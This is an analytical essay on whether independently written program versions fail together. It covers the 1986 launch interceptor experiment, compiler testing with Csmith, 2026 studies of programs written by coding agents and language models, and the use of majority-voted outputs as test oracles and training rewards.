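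Exact ties between a sum and a limit can be common, because sensors report values in fixed steps and designers like round limits. With readings in tenths, for example, many sets of three add up to exactly 0.6. If the sums were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, a difference in the sixteenth digit would almost never matter.

The radar coordinates in the 1986 launch interceptor inputs were also rounded to a fixed step, the nearest 0.1, and the programs made many comparisons with limits. But six of the versions matched the reference program on all 241 results for all one million inputs, so false alarms must have been rare among those programs, probably because every student had to use the six-digit comparison function.

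Testers could ignore disagreements when a value is very close to a limit, but they would miss more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms. For example, they could miss the mistake of the four students who compared cosines instead of angles, because it caused failures only when an angle was close to its limit. Another remedy is to have the versions exchange their calculated values and agree on one before comparing it with the limit. All versions will then make the same decision, but this again requires a common intermediate value.

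Some tasks have several correct answers even in exact arithmetic. If a program must find a shortest route between two towns and several routes tie for shortest, it may return any of them. Similarly, a program that sorts a list by date may put entries with the same date in any order. A vote counts these different correct answers separately. If three of five versions return three different correct routes and the other two return the same wrong route, the most common output is wrong.

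A specification can prevent false alarms when several outputs are correct by including a rule for ties, such as returning the route that comes first alphabetically. Alternatively, testers can check whether each output has the required properties, such as being a route of the right length. That requires a separate checking program and some way to know the right length, so testers again need part of an oracle.

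### Why the number of possible outputs matters

Agreement between two versions is weaker evidence that both are right when the output is yes or no than when many outputs are possible, because two wrong yes-or-no outputs always match. Suppose two versions are each wrong on 10 percent of inputs, independently. Both are right on 81 percent of inputs and both are wrong on 1 percent. If the output is yes or no, they agree on 82 percent of inputs, and one agreement in 82 is wrong. If there are 1,000 equally likely wrong outputs, two wrong outputs match in one of every 1,000 joint failures, so only about one agreement in 81,000 is wrong.

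McAllister and colleagues analyzed voting under the assumptions that versions fail independently and that all wrong outputs are equally likely. They found that choosing the most common output becomes more reliable as versions are added only if each version's probability of being right is greater than one divided by the number of possible outputs. This threshold is one half for two outputs and one tenth for ten.

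Their figures for 15 versions, each right only 40 percent of the time, show how much the number of possible outputs can matter. With two possible outputs, the vote is right 21 percent of the time, worse than a single version. With three, it is right 53 percent of the time. If there are so many possible outputs that wrong ones never match, the vote is right more than 99 percent of the time, since any two versions that agree must be correct.

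These gains disappear when versions share a mistake. McAllister and colleagues noted that if one wrong output is much more likely than the others, the system behaves as if it had only a few possible outputs. Suppose the two versions discussed earlier, each wrong on 10 percent of inputs, share a mistake that gives both the same wrong output on 1 percent of inputs. At least one in about 90 of their agreements is then wrong, however many outputs are possible. A long output protects well against coincidental agreement, but testers still have to consider how often the programmers misunderstood the same thing.

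### Comparing C compilers

Majority voting has worked well for testing compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) described Csmith, a tool that writes random programs in C. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's result differed from the majority, they suspected a fault in that compiler.

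"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years of testing compilers on randomly generated programs. The testing never showed a majority of compilers producing the same wrong result, or even two unrelated compilers doing so. Knight and Leveson had found correlated failures in N-version programming, but the paper reports no sign of them among unrelated compilers.

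Several features of the test favored this outcome. Csmith was designed to avoid generating programs whose behavior the C standard leaves undefined or lets compilers choose, and it left out floating-point arithmetic. Each program therefore had only one correct result, and rounding could not cause false alarms. Each program printed a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. Two unrelated mistakes would be very unlikely to give the same checksum, whereas two wrong launch decisions in 1986 had to match because each decision was a yes or no.

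Yang and colleagues suggested a further reason. Most of the bugs were in the parts of a compiler that work on its internal representation of a program, and unrelated compilers use very different representations. Their developers had different problems to solve, with different special cases, whereas the programmers in the 1986 experiment all had to handle the same geometry. In the terms of Littlewood and Miller's model, an input that was hard for one compiler was not especially likely to be hard for another.

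Comparison would have missed any program that all the compilers translated wrongly in the same way. No two compilers were found to produce the same wrong output, which is some evidence that such programs were rare. In the 1986 experiment, failures shared by two or three versions far outnumbered those shared by many, and it would be odd for compilers to share a mistake only when all of them made it. This reasoning applies to the kinds of programs that Csmith generated, and supports few conclusions about parts of the language it left out.

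## Do programs written by language models fail together?

The compilers that rarely shared a wrong output came from unrelated teams, each with its own internal design. Language models are less separate than those teams because their training data overlap, and a single model can write every version of a program. In June 2026, on the system safety mailing list, Martyn Thomas reminded Jones of Knight and Leveson's explanation that people taught in much the same way make the same oversights. Thomas thought several language models might similarly share weaknesses, and he hoped for more research before anyone relied on programs they wrote for safety.

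Two studies from 2026 looked for shared failures directly. One used the 1986 specification, and the other used 224 problems from programming contests.

### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues had coding agents write the launch interceptor program. A coding agent is a language model running inside a program, called a harness, that lets it edit files, run code and correct its own mistakes. Like the students, the agents received the specification, 15 worked examples and the six-digit comparison function. The researchers used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models. Each model wrote the program once in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

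Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Of the other 21, 12 never delivered the required program, five crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong output. The 48 versions that passed then ran on the same million inputs. Their results were compared with those of a new reference program in Python, and a version again failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Twenty-seven versions never failed, so a mistake in the reference program could have gone undetected only if all 27 shared it.

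The agents' versions failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for the students' versions in 1986. Shape of Code noted that the agents' error rates looked much lower, but the two averages don't show which group writes better programs because the tests chose inputs differently. Knight and Leveson used a realistic usage distribution, whereas Ron and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from all possible ones.

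### One mistake in eighteen programs

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, and independence predicts 115. The excess is 29 standard deviations. The totals that Ron and colleagues published are enough to work out how the failures were distributed:

| Number of versions | Failures of each | Failures in common with other versions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | None |
| 16 | 419 | The same 419 inputs |
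| 1 | 969 | Includes those 419 |
| 1 | 10,469 | Includes those 419 |
| 1 | 435 | None |
| 2 | 10 | The same 10 inputs |

This table matches several published figures. The failures add up to 18,597, or a mean of 387.44 across 48 versions, as reported. The 16 identical versions form 120 pairs and the two versions with 10 failures form one more, which matches the 121 pairs reported to have failed on exactly the same inputs. The coincident failures total 419 + 10 = 429.

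Versions failed identically across every division in the experiment, including language and harness. Judging from the number of matching pairs for each combination of languages, four of the 16 versions were in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust. In 87 of the 121 matching pairs, the two versions came from different harnesses.

The mistake behind the 419 inputs is in a test that makes up all of Condition 9 and part of Condition 14. The test is whether three points, with a given number of other points between them, cannot all fit inside or on a circle of a given radius. A program should calculate the smallest circle that encloses the three points, but many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three.

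The two circles can be very different. For example, a circle of radius 5 centered on (5, 0) passes through (0, 0) and (10, 0) and has (5, 1) inside it, but the circle through all three points has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't. The mistake matters whenever the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees, which is common. It probably caused so few failures because other sets of points usually masked the error.

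In 1986, the effect of the straight-line mistake depended on the rest of each student's program. By contrast, sixteen of the agents' programs, written in three languages, shared a mistake and were wrong on the same 419 inputs out of a million and on no others.

### An ambiguous angle

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is unconvincing for the circle errors, because whether points fit inside a circle of a given radius has a definite answer.

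But the specification was ambiguous about angles. Conditions 3 and 10 are true if an angle differs from π radians (180 degrees) by more than a given amount ε. A program can measure the angle on the inside and check whether it is below π − ε, or measure it on the outside and check whether it is above π + ε. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results when comparisons use six digits.

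Suppose ε is 0.1 and the inside angle is 3.041586. The angle and the limit π − 0.1 both round to 3.04159, so the program treats them as equal and the condition is false. The outside angle is 3.241599, which rounds to 3.24160. The limit π + 0.1 rounds to 3.24159, so the condition is true.

Programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the outside angle, while the reference program measured the inside one, so the Gemini programs failed on borderline inputs. These programs may be the two versions that shared 10 failures. If the reference program had used the outside angle, the same inputs would have counted as failures for the versions that used the inside one. This is another instance of the consistent comparison problem, and neither reading is clearly a fault.

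The other, more ordinary errors included using a wrong formula for the radius of a circle, calculating the distance to a line segment when the specification asked for the distance to an infinite line, and failing to check whether a condition applied.

### Were the agents' failures less correlated than the students'?

The agents' programs had 3.7 times as many coincident failures as independence predicts, and the students' programs had ten times as many. The agents' lower ratio is misleading as a sign of weaker correlation, because an input counts once whether two versions fail on it or 18.

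Counting pairs of versions that failed on the same input reverses the result. The 18 versions that failed on each of the 419 inputs form 153 pairs, which gives about 64,000 paired failures. That is about 550 times the roughly 116 that independence predicts. In 1986 the ratio was about 36.

Ron and colleagues found 419 coincident failures within each language, where independence predicts 2.7 for Pascal, 24 for Python and 4.9 for Rust. For all 48 versions together, the observed count was only 3.7 times the prediction. They attribute this smaller excess to greater variety in the whole population. The same counting rule explains it more simply. All three languages failed on the same 419 inputs, so combining them barely raised the observed count, while the expected count rose with the number of pairs.

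Shape of Code gives different figures for the three languages: 6 expected and 426 observed for Pascal, 57 and 424 for Python, and 6 and 424 for Rust. The post does not explain the difference. The failure counts in the table above reproduce the expected numbers from Ron and colleagues. In both sets, the observed numbers far exceed the expected ones.

### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions. On average, a majority of the versions in a group failed on 131 inputs in a million, about a third of the average for one version, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

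The circle mistake accounts for 5,406 of the 5,452 groups that failed. A group loses its majority on all 419 inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18 versions with that mistake. There are 4,590 groups (153 × 30) with exactly two such members and 816 with three. The other 46 failing groups contain both of the versions with 10 failures.

Almost every group of three therefore got either all 419 of these inputs right (about 68 percent of groups) or all of them wrong (31 percent). Most of the faulty versions also failed on all 419 when run alone. On average, a single version failed on 157 of these inputs and a majority of three failed on 131.

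Most of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, a single version averages 173 failures and a majority of three averages 123, a 1.4-fold gain. The students' versions still gained 11-fold after the same adjustment.

Larger groups would not have helped much either. By the same counting, a majority of five fails on 111 inputs on average, compared with 131 for three. In 1986, going from three versions to five cut the failures from 37 to under 10. Adding programs helped less this time because 18 of the 48 agents' programs failed on the hardest inputs, an estimated difficulty of 0.375, whereas no input made more than 8 of the students' 27 versions fail. A group would need 37 of the 48 agents' programs to guarantee a correct majority on every input.

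Mixing languages made no difference to the main mistake. A group with one Pascal, one Python and one Rust version has a 31.8 percent chance of failing on the 419 inputs, compared with 31.3 percent for a group chosen without regard to language.

The harness and its models mattered more. None of the 11 admitted programs from Codex failed on any of the million inputs, so a developer who used only Codex would have gained nothing by adding other vendors' programs, but would not have known this beforehand.

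All these figures come from versions of one small program whose specification has been public for decades. The models may have seen the specification, solutions to it or papers about its pitfalls during training. That could have made their programs more reliable or more alike, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Each combination of harness, model and language also produced only one program. Ron and colleagues expect that running the agents again would change the exact counts, and a few more or fewer programs with the circle mistake would change the gain from voting considerably.

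### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira and colleagues used many more problems but did less testing on each. They asked twelve models for programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of language and prompt, for a total of 900 programs.

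The researchers chose the 224 problems from 1,651, leaving out those that were too easy or too hard for earlier models. For each problem they prepared 10 ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. They discarded any program that failed one of three basic tests, much as an acceptance test would. This removed 41 percent of the programs. Another 40 percent passed every test, and the remaining 19 percent passed only some.

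To compare two programs that fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, Nogueira and colleagues start from the baseline already described, E = F₁F₂/T shared failures. They subtract this from the observed number O and divide by the standard deviation:

Z = (O − E) / √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))).

Z is zero if the programs share as many failures as chance would produce, and positive if they share more. Suppose each of two programs fails two of 10 tests. The expected overlap is 0.4 tests, with a standard deviation of 0.53. Z is 3 if both fail the same two tests and 1.1 if they share one failure.

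The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and 66 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. On edge cases, the average was 3.39 and the share of such pairs was 72 percent. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that harder inputs make failures more correlated.

Part of that rise comes from the formula, because the maximum Z grows with the number of tests, T. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests get Z = √(T − 1), which is 3 with 10 tests and about 4.4 with 21. The average of 2.04 is about 68 percent of its maximum, and 3.39 is about 77 percent. The correlation was higher on edge cases, but the Z values overstate the difference.

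With so few tests, Z can also exaggerate the evidence from a single pair. If two programs each fail one of 10 tests and it is the same test, Z is 3, but this would happen by chance one time in ten. The overall result is still persuasive because it held for all the models and for several ways of filtering the programs.

### Mixing models, languages and prompts

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved. For a group of versions, let a be the proportion that pass every test on their own. Let v be 1 if the majority is right on every test and 0 if it isn't. Let r be the probability that the majority would be right on every test if the versions failed independently. *Redundancy effectiveness* is

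(v − a) / (r − a),

with the top and bottom each added up over many groups before dividing.

For example, suppose three versions each fail one of 20 tests. None passes every test alone, so a is 0, and r is 0.86. If they fail three different tests, the vote corrects every failure and v is 1. If two of them fail the same test, v is 0. If each case occurs in half of such groups, v averages 0.5 and the effectiveness is 0.5/0.86, or 0.58.

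Groups of three achieved 0.43 of the gain that independence would allow, and groups of five achieved 0.44. The results depended on what the versions in a group had in common:

| What the versions have in common | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
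| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most for each of the twelve. Using different languages helped a little. Asking for an unconventional solution or step-by-step reasoning hardly changed which tests the programs failed.

The program texts followed a similar pattern. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, C++ programs from the same model averaged 0.76 and those from different models averaged 0.55. Using the same prompt raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03.

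Yet groups of versions written by a single model were right more often than mixed groups. With three versions, the majority passed every test 92 percent of the time in single-model groups and 90 percent in mixed groups. With five versions, the figures were 94 and 91 percent.

The filter explains this. Suppose 50 programs from a strong model pass the basic tests and only 10 from a weak one do. A group of three can be chosen in 19,600 ways from the strong model's programs and 120 ways from the weak model's, so nearly all the single-model groups consist of strong programs. Every mixed group contains at least one weak program. The single-model groups therefore start from better programs, even though voting adds less to them.

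GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached a reliability of 0.98 by itself, slightly above the 0.97 of the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini. Voting gained the most when it combined GPT-OSS programs with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least with theirs. Three versions from these two models achieved 59% of the possible gain, and five achieved 69%. For one pair of weak models, a vote among five versions was less reliable than a single version.

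The average reliability of a single program, 0.88, is hard to reconcile with the filtering figures. If 40 percent of all programs passed every test and 19 percent passed only some, about 68 percent of the programs that survived the filter were fully correct. The voting results may cover only the ordinary tests, which would leave out the inputs on which failures overlapped most.

### Different failures with the same cause

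Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems. When programs failed the same tests, the cause was usually clear. For one problem, many programs repeated a step K times instead of using a direct formula, so they ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. For another problem, programs reserved too much memory for local data and crashed.

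Programs that failed on different tests often failed for the same reason. In one problem about values arranged on a grid, the 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored where the values were.

Nogueira and colleagues regard such variety as an illusion of diversity. This is fair if the aim is to find programs based on different reasoning. But different failure patterns are useful for voting whatever their cause, because a majority can correct a failure that occurs in only one version. The cosine mistake of 1986 also rarely made versions fail together. The number of causes also depends on how broadly each is defined, and "relied on totals" is a broad definition.

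The problems date from 2021, so the models may have seen solutions during training. Nogueira and colleagues doubt that this explains the correlation. They argue that a memorized solution would be correct and so could not cause a failure. They also point out that the strongest models, which would presumably remember the most, had the least correlated failures. This is reasonable, though a model could also have learned a common wrong solution.

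The age and size of the models are a more serious limitation. The twelve include GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and several models small enough to run on a single computer, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest systems partly because of cost. Stronger models made fewer of the simple errors that weaker ones shared, so the correlation between the best current models could be lower than these averages. However, programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

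*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, a third 2026 study, examined human-written programs, model-written programs, and combinations of the two. It similarly concluded that model-written programs can make a system more reliable, but that the gain depends on the specification, the language and how the programs were generated, and that correlated failures remain.

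Security flaws recur across models too. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation scripts. All three wrote email senders that let an attacker insert instructions into a message template, and folder-watching scripts that could be directed to files outside the intended folder. The models made the same kinds of mistake, but this doesn't show that their scripts fail on the same inputs.

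### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models tend to make the same mistakes when answering questions, which may help explain why their programs fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random choice would give 33 percent. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

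This seems to contradict Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models had less in common with the rest, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs failed the same tests. Two accurate models could rarely fail together and still give the same wrong answer when they do. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons why models from OpenAI and Anthropic confidently chose the same wrong answers, although it found only 12 such cases and the result was not statistically significant.

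Shared errors reduce the value of a large panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine models as judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, and independence predicts fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

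which is 2.2 for this panel. However many judges join, the number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, unless the new ones are less correlated with the rest.

Voting can be less accurate than using the best model alone when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, and the best model was right on 91 percent. But at least one model was right on 98 percent. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

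In one part of *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 18 newer models wrote solutions to 63 difficult contest problems. All 18 failed on five of the problems, or 7.9 percent. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 18 percent. No method of choosing among the programs can succeed on such problems, because none of the programs is correct.

Chen also proved that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail. They do not determine how often a majority fails either, as an example with two fair coin tosses shows. Version 1 fails if the first coin lands heads, version 2 fails if the second does, and version 3 fails if the coins match. Each version fails half the time, and any two of them fail independently. A majority fails only when both coins land heads, which is a quarter of the time. If version 3 instead fails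 when the coins differ, every pair is still independent, but a majority fails three quarters of the time. The pairwise statistic that Nogueira and colleagues used cannot distinguish these cases, so their direct measurements of voting are a better guide to how much it helps.

On general questions, Chen found that a vote among three models of unequal quality was usually less accurate than the best model alone. Mixing models worked better when they were about equally good. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models. A vote among three different models was about 3 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best one.

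Even a clear drop in correlation may prevent few shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

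Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 percent of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8 percent of those claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, but lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared mistakes rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The families differed in accuracy as well as in which claims they got wrong, so a developer who chooses a second model only because another company made it may get a less accurate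 one.

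## When agreement among model-written programs can serve as an oracle

Shared mistakes do the most harm when a vote among the programs is the only check on their outputs. Developers who train coding models now often rely on such a vote alone. They have a model write several solutions to a problem, run the solutions on a set of test inputs, and take the most common output for each input as the expected one. They can then use the inputs and expected outputs as a test suite to choose which program to keep, or which programs to reward when training another model.

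They do this because they need hundreds of thousands of problems, and a problem that a model has just invented comes with no correct solution.

### What more samples converge on

Eckhardt and Lee assume that versions are separate random draws from one population, which is only roughly true of human teams. It is exactly true of programs generated by sending the same prompt to the same model many times with the same settings, because the model writes each program without seeing the others. The population is every program the model might write for that prompt, weighted by its probability, and θ(x) is the chance that the next program fails on input x.

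Eckhardt and Lee's result for large groups therefore applies directly. As the number of samples grows, the share of programs that give each output approaches the model's probability of producing it, so the vote selects the output the model is most likely to produce. That output can be correct even if most programs fail, provided that more than two outputs are possible and the failing programs are spread across different wrong outputs.

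Errors in model-written programs are often not scattered enough for voting to be reliable. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, describe a contest problem that OpenAI's GPT-4o solves only 7 percent of the time. Another 23 percent of its programs share one wrong behavior because they fail to advance a counter in a loop. A vote among a handful of samples might select a correct program by luck, but a vote among hundreds selects the shared wrong behavior.

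Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. One is sampling noise, when a small sample happens to favor an output that isn't the model's most common one. The other is bias, when the most common output is itself wrong. For questions with two possible answers, they prove that the chance of m samples favoring the less common answer is at most

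exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

where ρ is the probability that one sample is right. If ρ is 0.2, a majority of 25 samples has at most a 1.1 percent chance of being right (the exact figure is 0.04 percent), although a single sample is right 20 percent of the time. More samples remove the noise but leave the bias, and here the noise was the only thing that ever made the vote correct. Wang and colleagues add that, without outside information, one generally can't tell whether a decisive majority is right or wrong.

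### Two models with the same error rate

The average error rate doesn't determine how far to trust agreement. Suppose a model's programs answer yes or no and fail on 10 percent of inputs on average. In Case A, all inputs are equally hard, so θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is always 0.1. In Case B, one input in ten has θ = 0.8 and the rest have θ of about 0.022, which gives the same average.

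In Case A, two programs fail independently, so 1.2 percent of their agreements are wrong, as calculated earlier. In Case B,

- both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.022², or 6.4 percent of inputs,
- both are right on 0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.978², or 86.4 percent.

They agree on 92.9 percent of inputs, and 6.9 percent of those agreements are wrong. The same calculation gives the results for stricter rules and larger groups:

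| Rule for accepting an output | Case A: inputs accepted | Case A: accepted outputs that are wrong | Case B: inputs accepted | Case B: accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no check | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Two programs agree | 82% | 1.2% | 93% | 6.9% |
| Five programs all agree | 59% | 0.002% | 84% | 3.9% |
| Majority of 25 | 100% | under 0.0001% | 100% | 10% |
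| At least 23 of 25 agree | 54% | under 0.0001% | 89% | 1.1% |
| All 25 agree | 7% | under 0.0001% | 51% | 0.07% |

The programs in Case B agree more often than those in Case A, but far more of their agreements are wrong. A developer who judges quality by how often programs agree would prefer Case B.

Taking a majority of 25 programs doesn't help in Case B, since the majority is almost always right on the easy inputs and wrong on the hard ones. Requiring near-unanimity does help, because one program in five is right even on the hard inputs, so a group of 25 will usually include enough dissenters to prevent acceptance. This protection depends on θ staying well below 1. If every program the model can write is wrong on the same 1 percent of inputs, at least 1 percent of the accepted outputs will be wrong under any of these rules.

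### How accurate the voted outputs have been

The most favorable measurement comes from *rStar-Coder* (2025), which describes a training set of 418,000 contest problems, about 380,000 of them invented by a model. QWQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, wrote 16 solutions to each invented problem. To check majority voting among such solutions, the researchers applied it to 64 human-written problems that had correct programs. The majority output was right for 96.8 percent of 3,150 test inputs. When they instead asked GPT-4o to write inputs and expected outputs without running any program, 12.7 percent of the outputs were right.

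*rStar-Coder* explains this success by arguing that incorrect programs tend to produce different outputs, while correct ones produce the same outputs. A group had to agree on at least 50 inputs, which rules out nearly all coincidental agreement but not shared mistakes. Shared mistakes probably account for many of the remaining 3.2 percent.

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much voting accuracy improves with more programs. They took 500 contest tasks with known answers, kept 20 test inputs for each, and had DeepSeek-R1 write the solutions. The voted output was right 94.4 percent of the time with 4 programs, 94.7 percent with 8 and 95.1 percent with 16. Quadrupling the number of programs removed only about an eighth of the errors. On problems from the website CodeChef, accuracy was 92.8 percent at all three sizes. One would expect this if the model's most common output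 was wrong on most of the remaining inputs.

The errors also seem to cluster by problem. Wu and colleagues used the voted outputs to choose one program per task, then ran it on the 20 tests with known answers. With eight candidates, the chosen programs passed 92.2 percent of the tests overall, and 85 percent of the programs passed all 20, so the other 15 percent failed about half of their tests on average. A program that fails that often is usually based on a misreading of the problem or a wrong algorithm. In that case, adding inputs for the same problem would produce more wrong expected outputs and little new evidence about whether the vote can be trusted.

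Voting can still be a good way to choose a program. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, drew 64 programs per problem from a small Qwen3 model, discarded any that crashed or timed out, and kept the one whose outputs matched the others' most often. An average program solved 30.8 percent of the problems, and the chosen one solved 41.2 percent. At least one of the 64 programs was right on 48.9 percent of the problems, so voting achieved over half of the improvement possible from a perfect choice. They used the benchmark's own test inputs, and a developer who has to write the inputs may get worse results.

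Accuracy was much lower on harder material. Dai and colleagues drew 30 programs per problem from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and grouped programs that behaved identically. The largest group was wrong in 52 percent of cases. Where at least one program was right, a wrong group was larger than every correct group in only 12 percent of cases. These figures imply that the model produced no correct program in roughly 45 percent of all cases, which accounts for most of the errors, and produced one that was outvoted in about 7 percent. When no program is correct, a rule for rejecting all the programs would help, but a better way to choose among them would not.

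Newer models are more capable than all the models in these tests and should do better on the same problems. But developers want problems that are difficult for the model they are training, so they have a reason to keep moving to harder problems, on which votes are less reliable.

### What an agreement filter keeps

Many projects keep a test only if enough programs agree on its output. Suppose a developer in Case B starts with 1,000 inputs, 100 of them hard, and keeps those on which five programs all agree. The developer keeps about 804 of the 900 easy inputs, essentially all with the right expected output, and about 33 of the 100 hard inputs, nearly all with the wrong expected output. The filter discards two thirds of the hard inputs, which would have made the most useful tests, and a correct program would fail nearly all of the hard tests that remain.

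*rStar-Coder* selected whole problems in a similar way, dropping an invented problem if fewer than 60 percent of the solutions gave identical outputs. The threshold was 40 percent for problems based on difficult ones from the website Codeforces. About 24 percent of the 1.57 million problems passed, including 34 percent of those modeled on the USA Computing Olympiad and 7 percent of those modeled on the International Olympiad in Informatics.

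The filter is meant to remove problems that are impossible to solve, and some of the discarded ones probably were. However, it also removes solvable problems on which the model makes many different mistakes, and keeps those on which it consistently makes the same mistake. The 96.8 percent accuracy was measured on problems written by people, so it may not hold for the invented problems that passed the filter.

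Wu and colleagues had people inspect 150 of their invented tasks. The voted outputs were correct for 87.3 percent of them, clearly below the accuracy on tasks with known answers. Given the sample size, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 19 percent. Of the wrong outputs, 94 percent occurred because the task asked for a function but didn't say how the program should read its input or print its result. The expected output for these tasks was blank, presumably because the programs all defined the function and printed nothing, and therefore agreed. Wu and colleagues then added a filter that rejects such tasks.

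They had already removed about 37 percent of their tasks because GPT-5, a stronger model, passed none of the tests for them, which they took as a sign that the tasks were ambiguous or incomplete. But GPT-5 would also fail every test if it solved the problem correctly and the other models had outvoted the right answer. The filter removes the task in either case, and it keeps any task on which GPT-5 makes the same mistake as the others.

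A further check was to set aside half of the tests and accept a program only if it also came first on that half. This guards against choosing a program that did well by luck, but not against a shared mistake, because the same vote produced the expected outputs for both halves.

### When training rewards agreement

Rewarding a model for writing programs that match the majority output creates a feedback loop, because training makes such programs more likely and the next vote more one-sided.

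Suppose each round of training doubles the odds that a program gives the most common output for an input. After two rounds in Case B, the failure rate falls from 2.2 to 0.6 percent on easy inputs and rises from 80 to 94 percent on hard ones. The average error rate barely changes, from 10 to 9.9 percent. The share of inputs on which a pair of programs agrees rises from 93 to 98 percent, and the share of those agreements that are wrong rises from 6.9 to 9.1 percent. The chance that at least one of ten programs is right on a hard input drops from 89 to 45 percent.

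Launer and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they trained their Qwen3 model on voted outputs. Its average success rate rose from 30.8 percent to between 34.4 and 36.9 percent across four settings. When they trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half, the rate rose from 31.6 to 34.5 percent, so some of what the model learned carried over to new problems. But the share of problems that at least one of 64 programs solved fell from 48.9 percent to between 44.2 and 46.6 percent. The standard errors after training were about 4 points, so this drop could be due to chance, though it occurred in all four settings.

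Voting succeeded 38.9 to 40.5 percent of the time after training, no better than the 41.2 percent before it. Launer and colleagues concluded that training had mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt what a vote would already have chosen.

They blame agreement on wrong solutions for the lack of further progress, and contrast their results with larger gains in mathematics. The difference depends on how many attempts get the wrong reward when the voted answer is wrong. Suppose that of 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, four give the same wrong answer, two are correct and ten give various other wrong answers. If the four win the vote, they are wrongly rewarded and the two correct attempts wrongly get nothing, but the other ten are correctly denied a reward. If instead 14 of 16 programs share a mistake and the other two are correct, all 16 get the wrong reward.

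The method has also failed outside programming. Wang and colleagues compared their own training method with an existing one that rewards answers for matching the majority, using mathematics and knowledge questions. They reported that the existing method raised accuracy in 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in four and made training collapse in three. Two of the collapses came on a mathematics contest where the untrained model was right less than 1 percent of the time, so its most common answer was probably almost always wrong. One model improved from 51 to 62 percent on one set of mathematics problems but fell from 40 to 11 percent on another.

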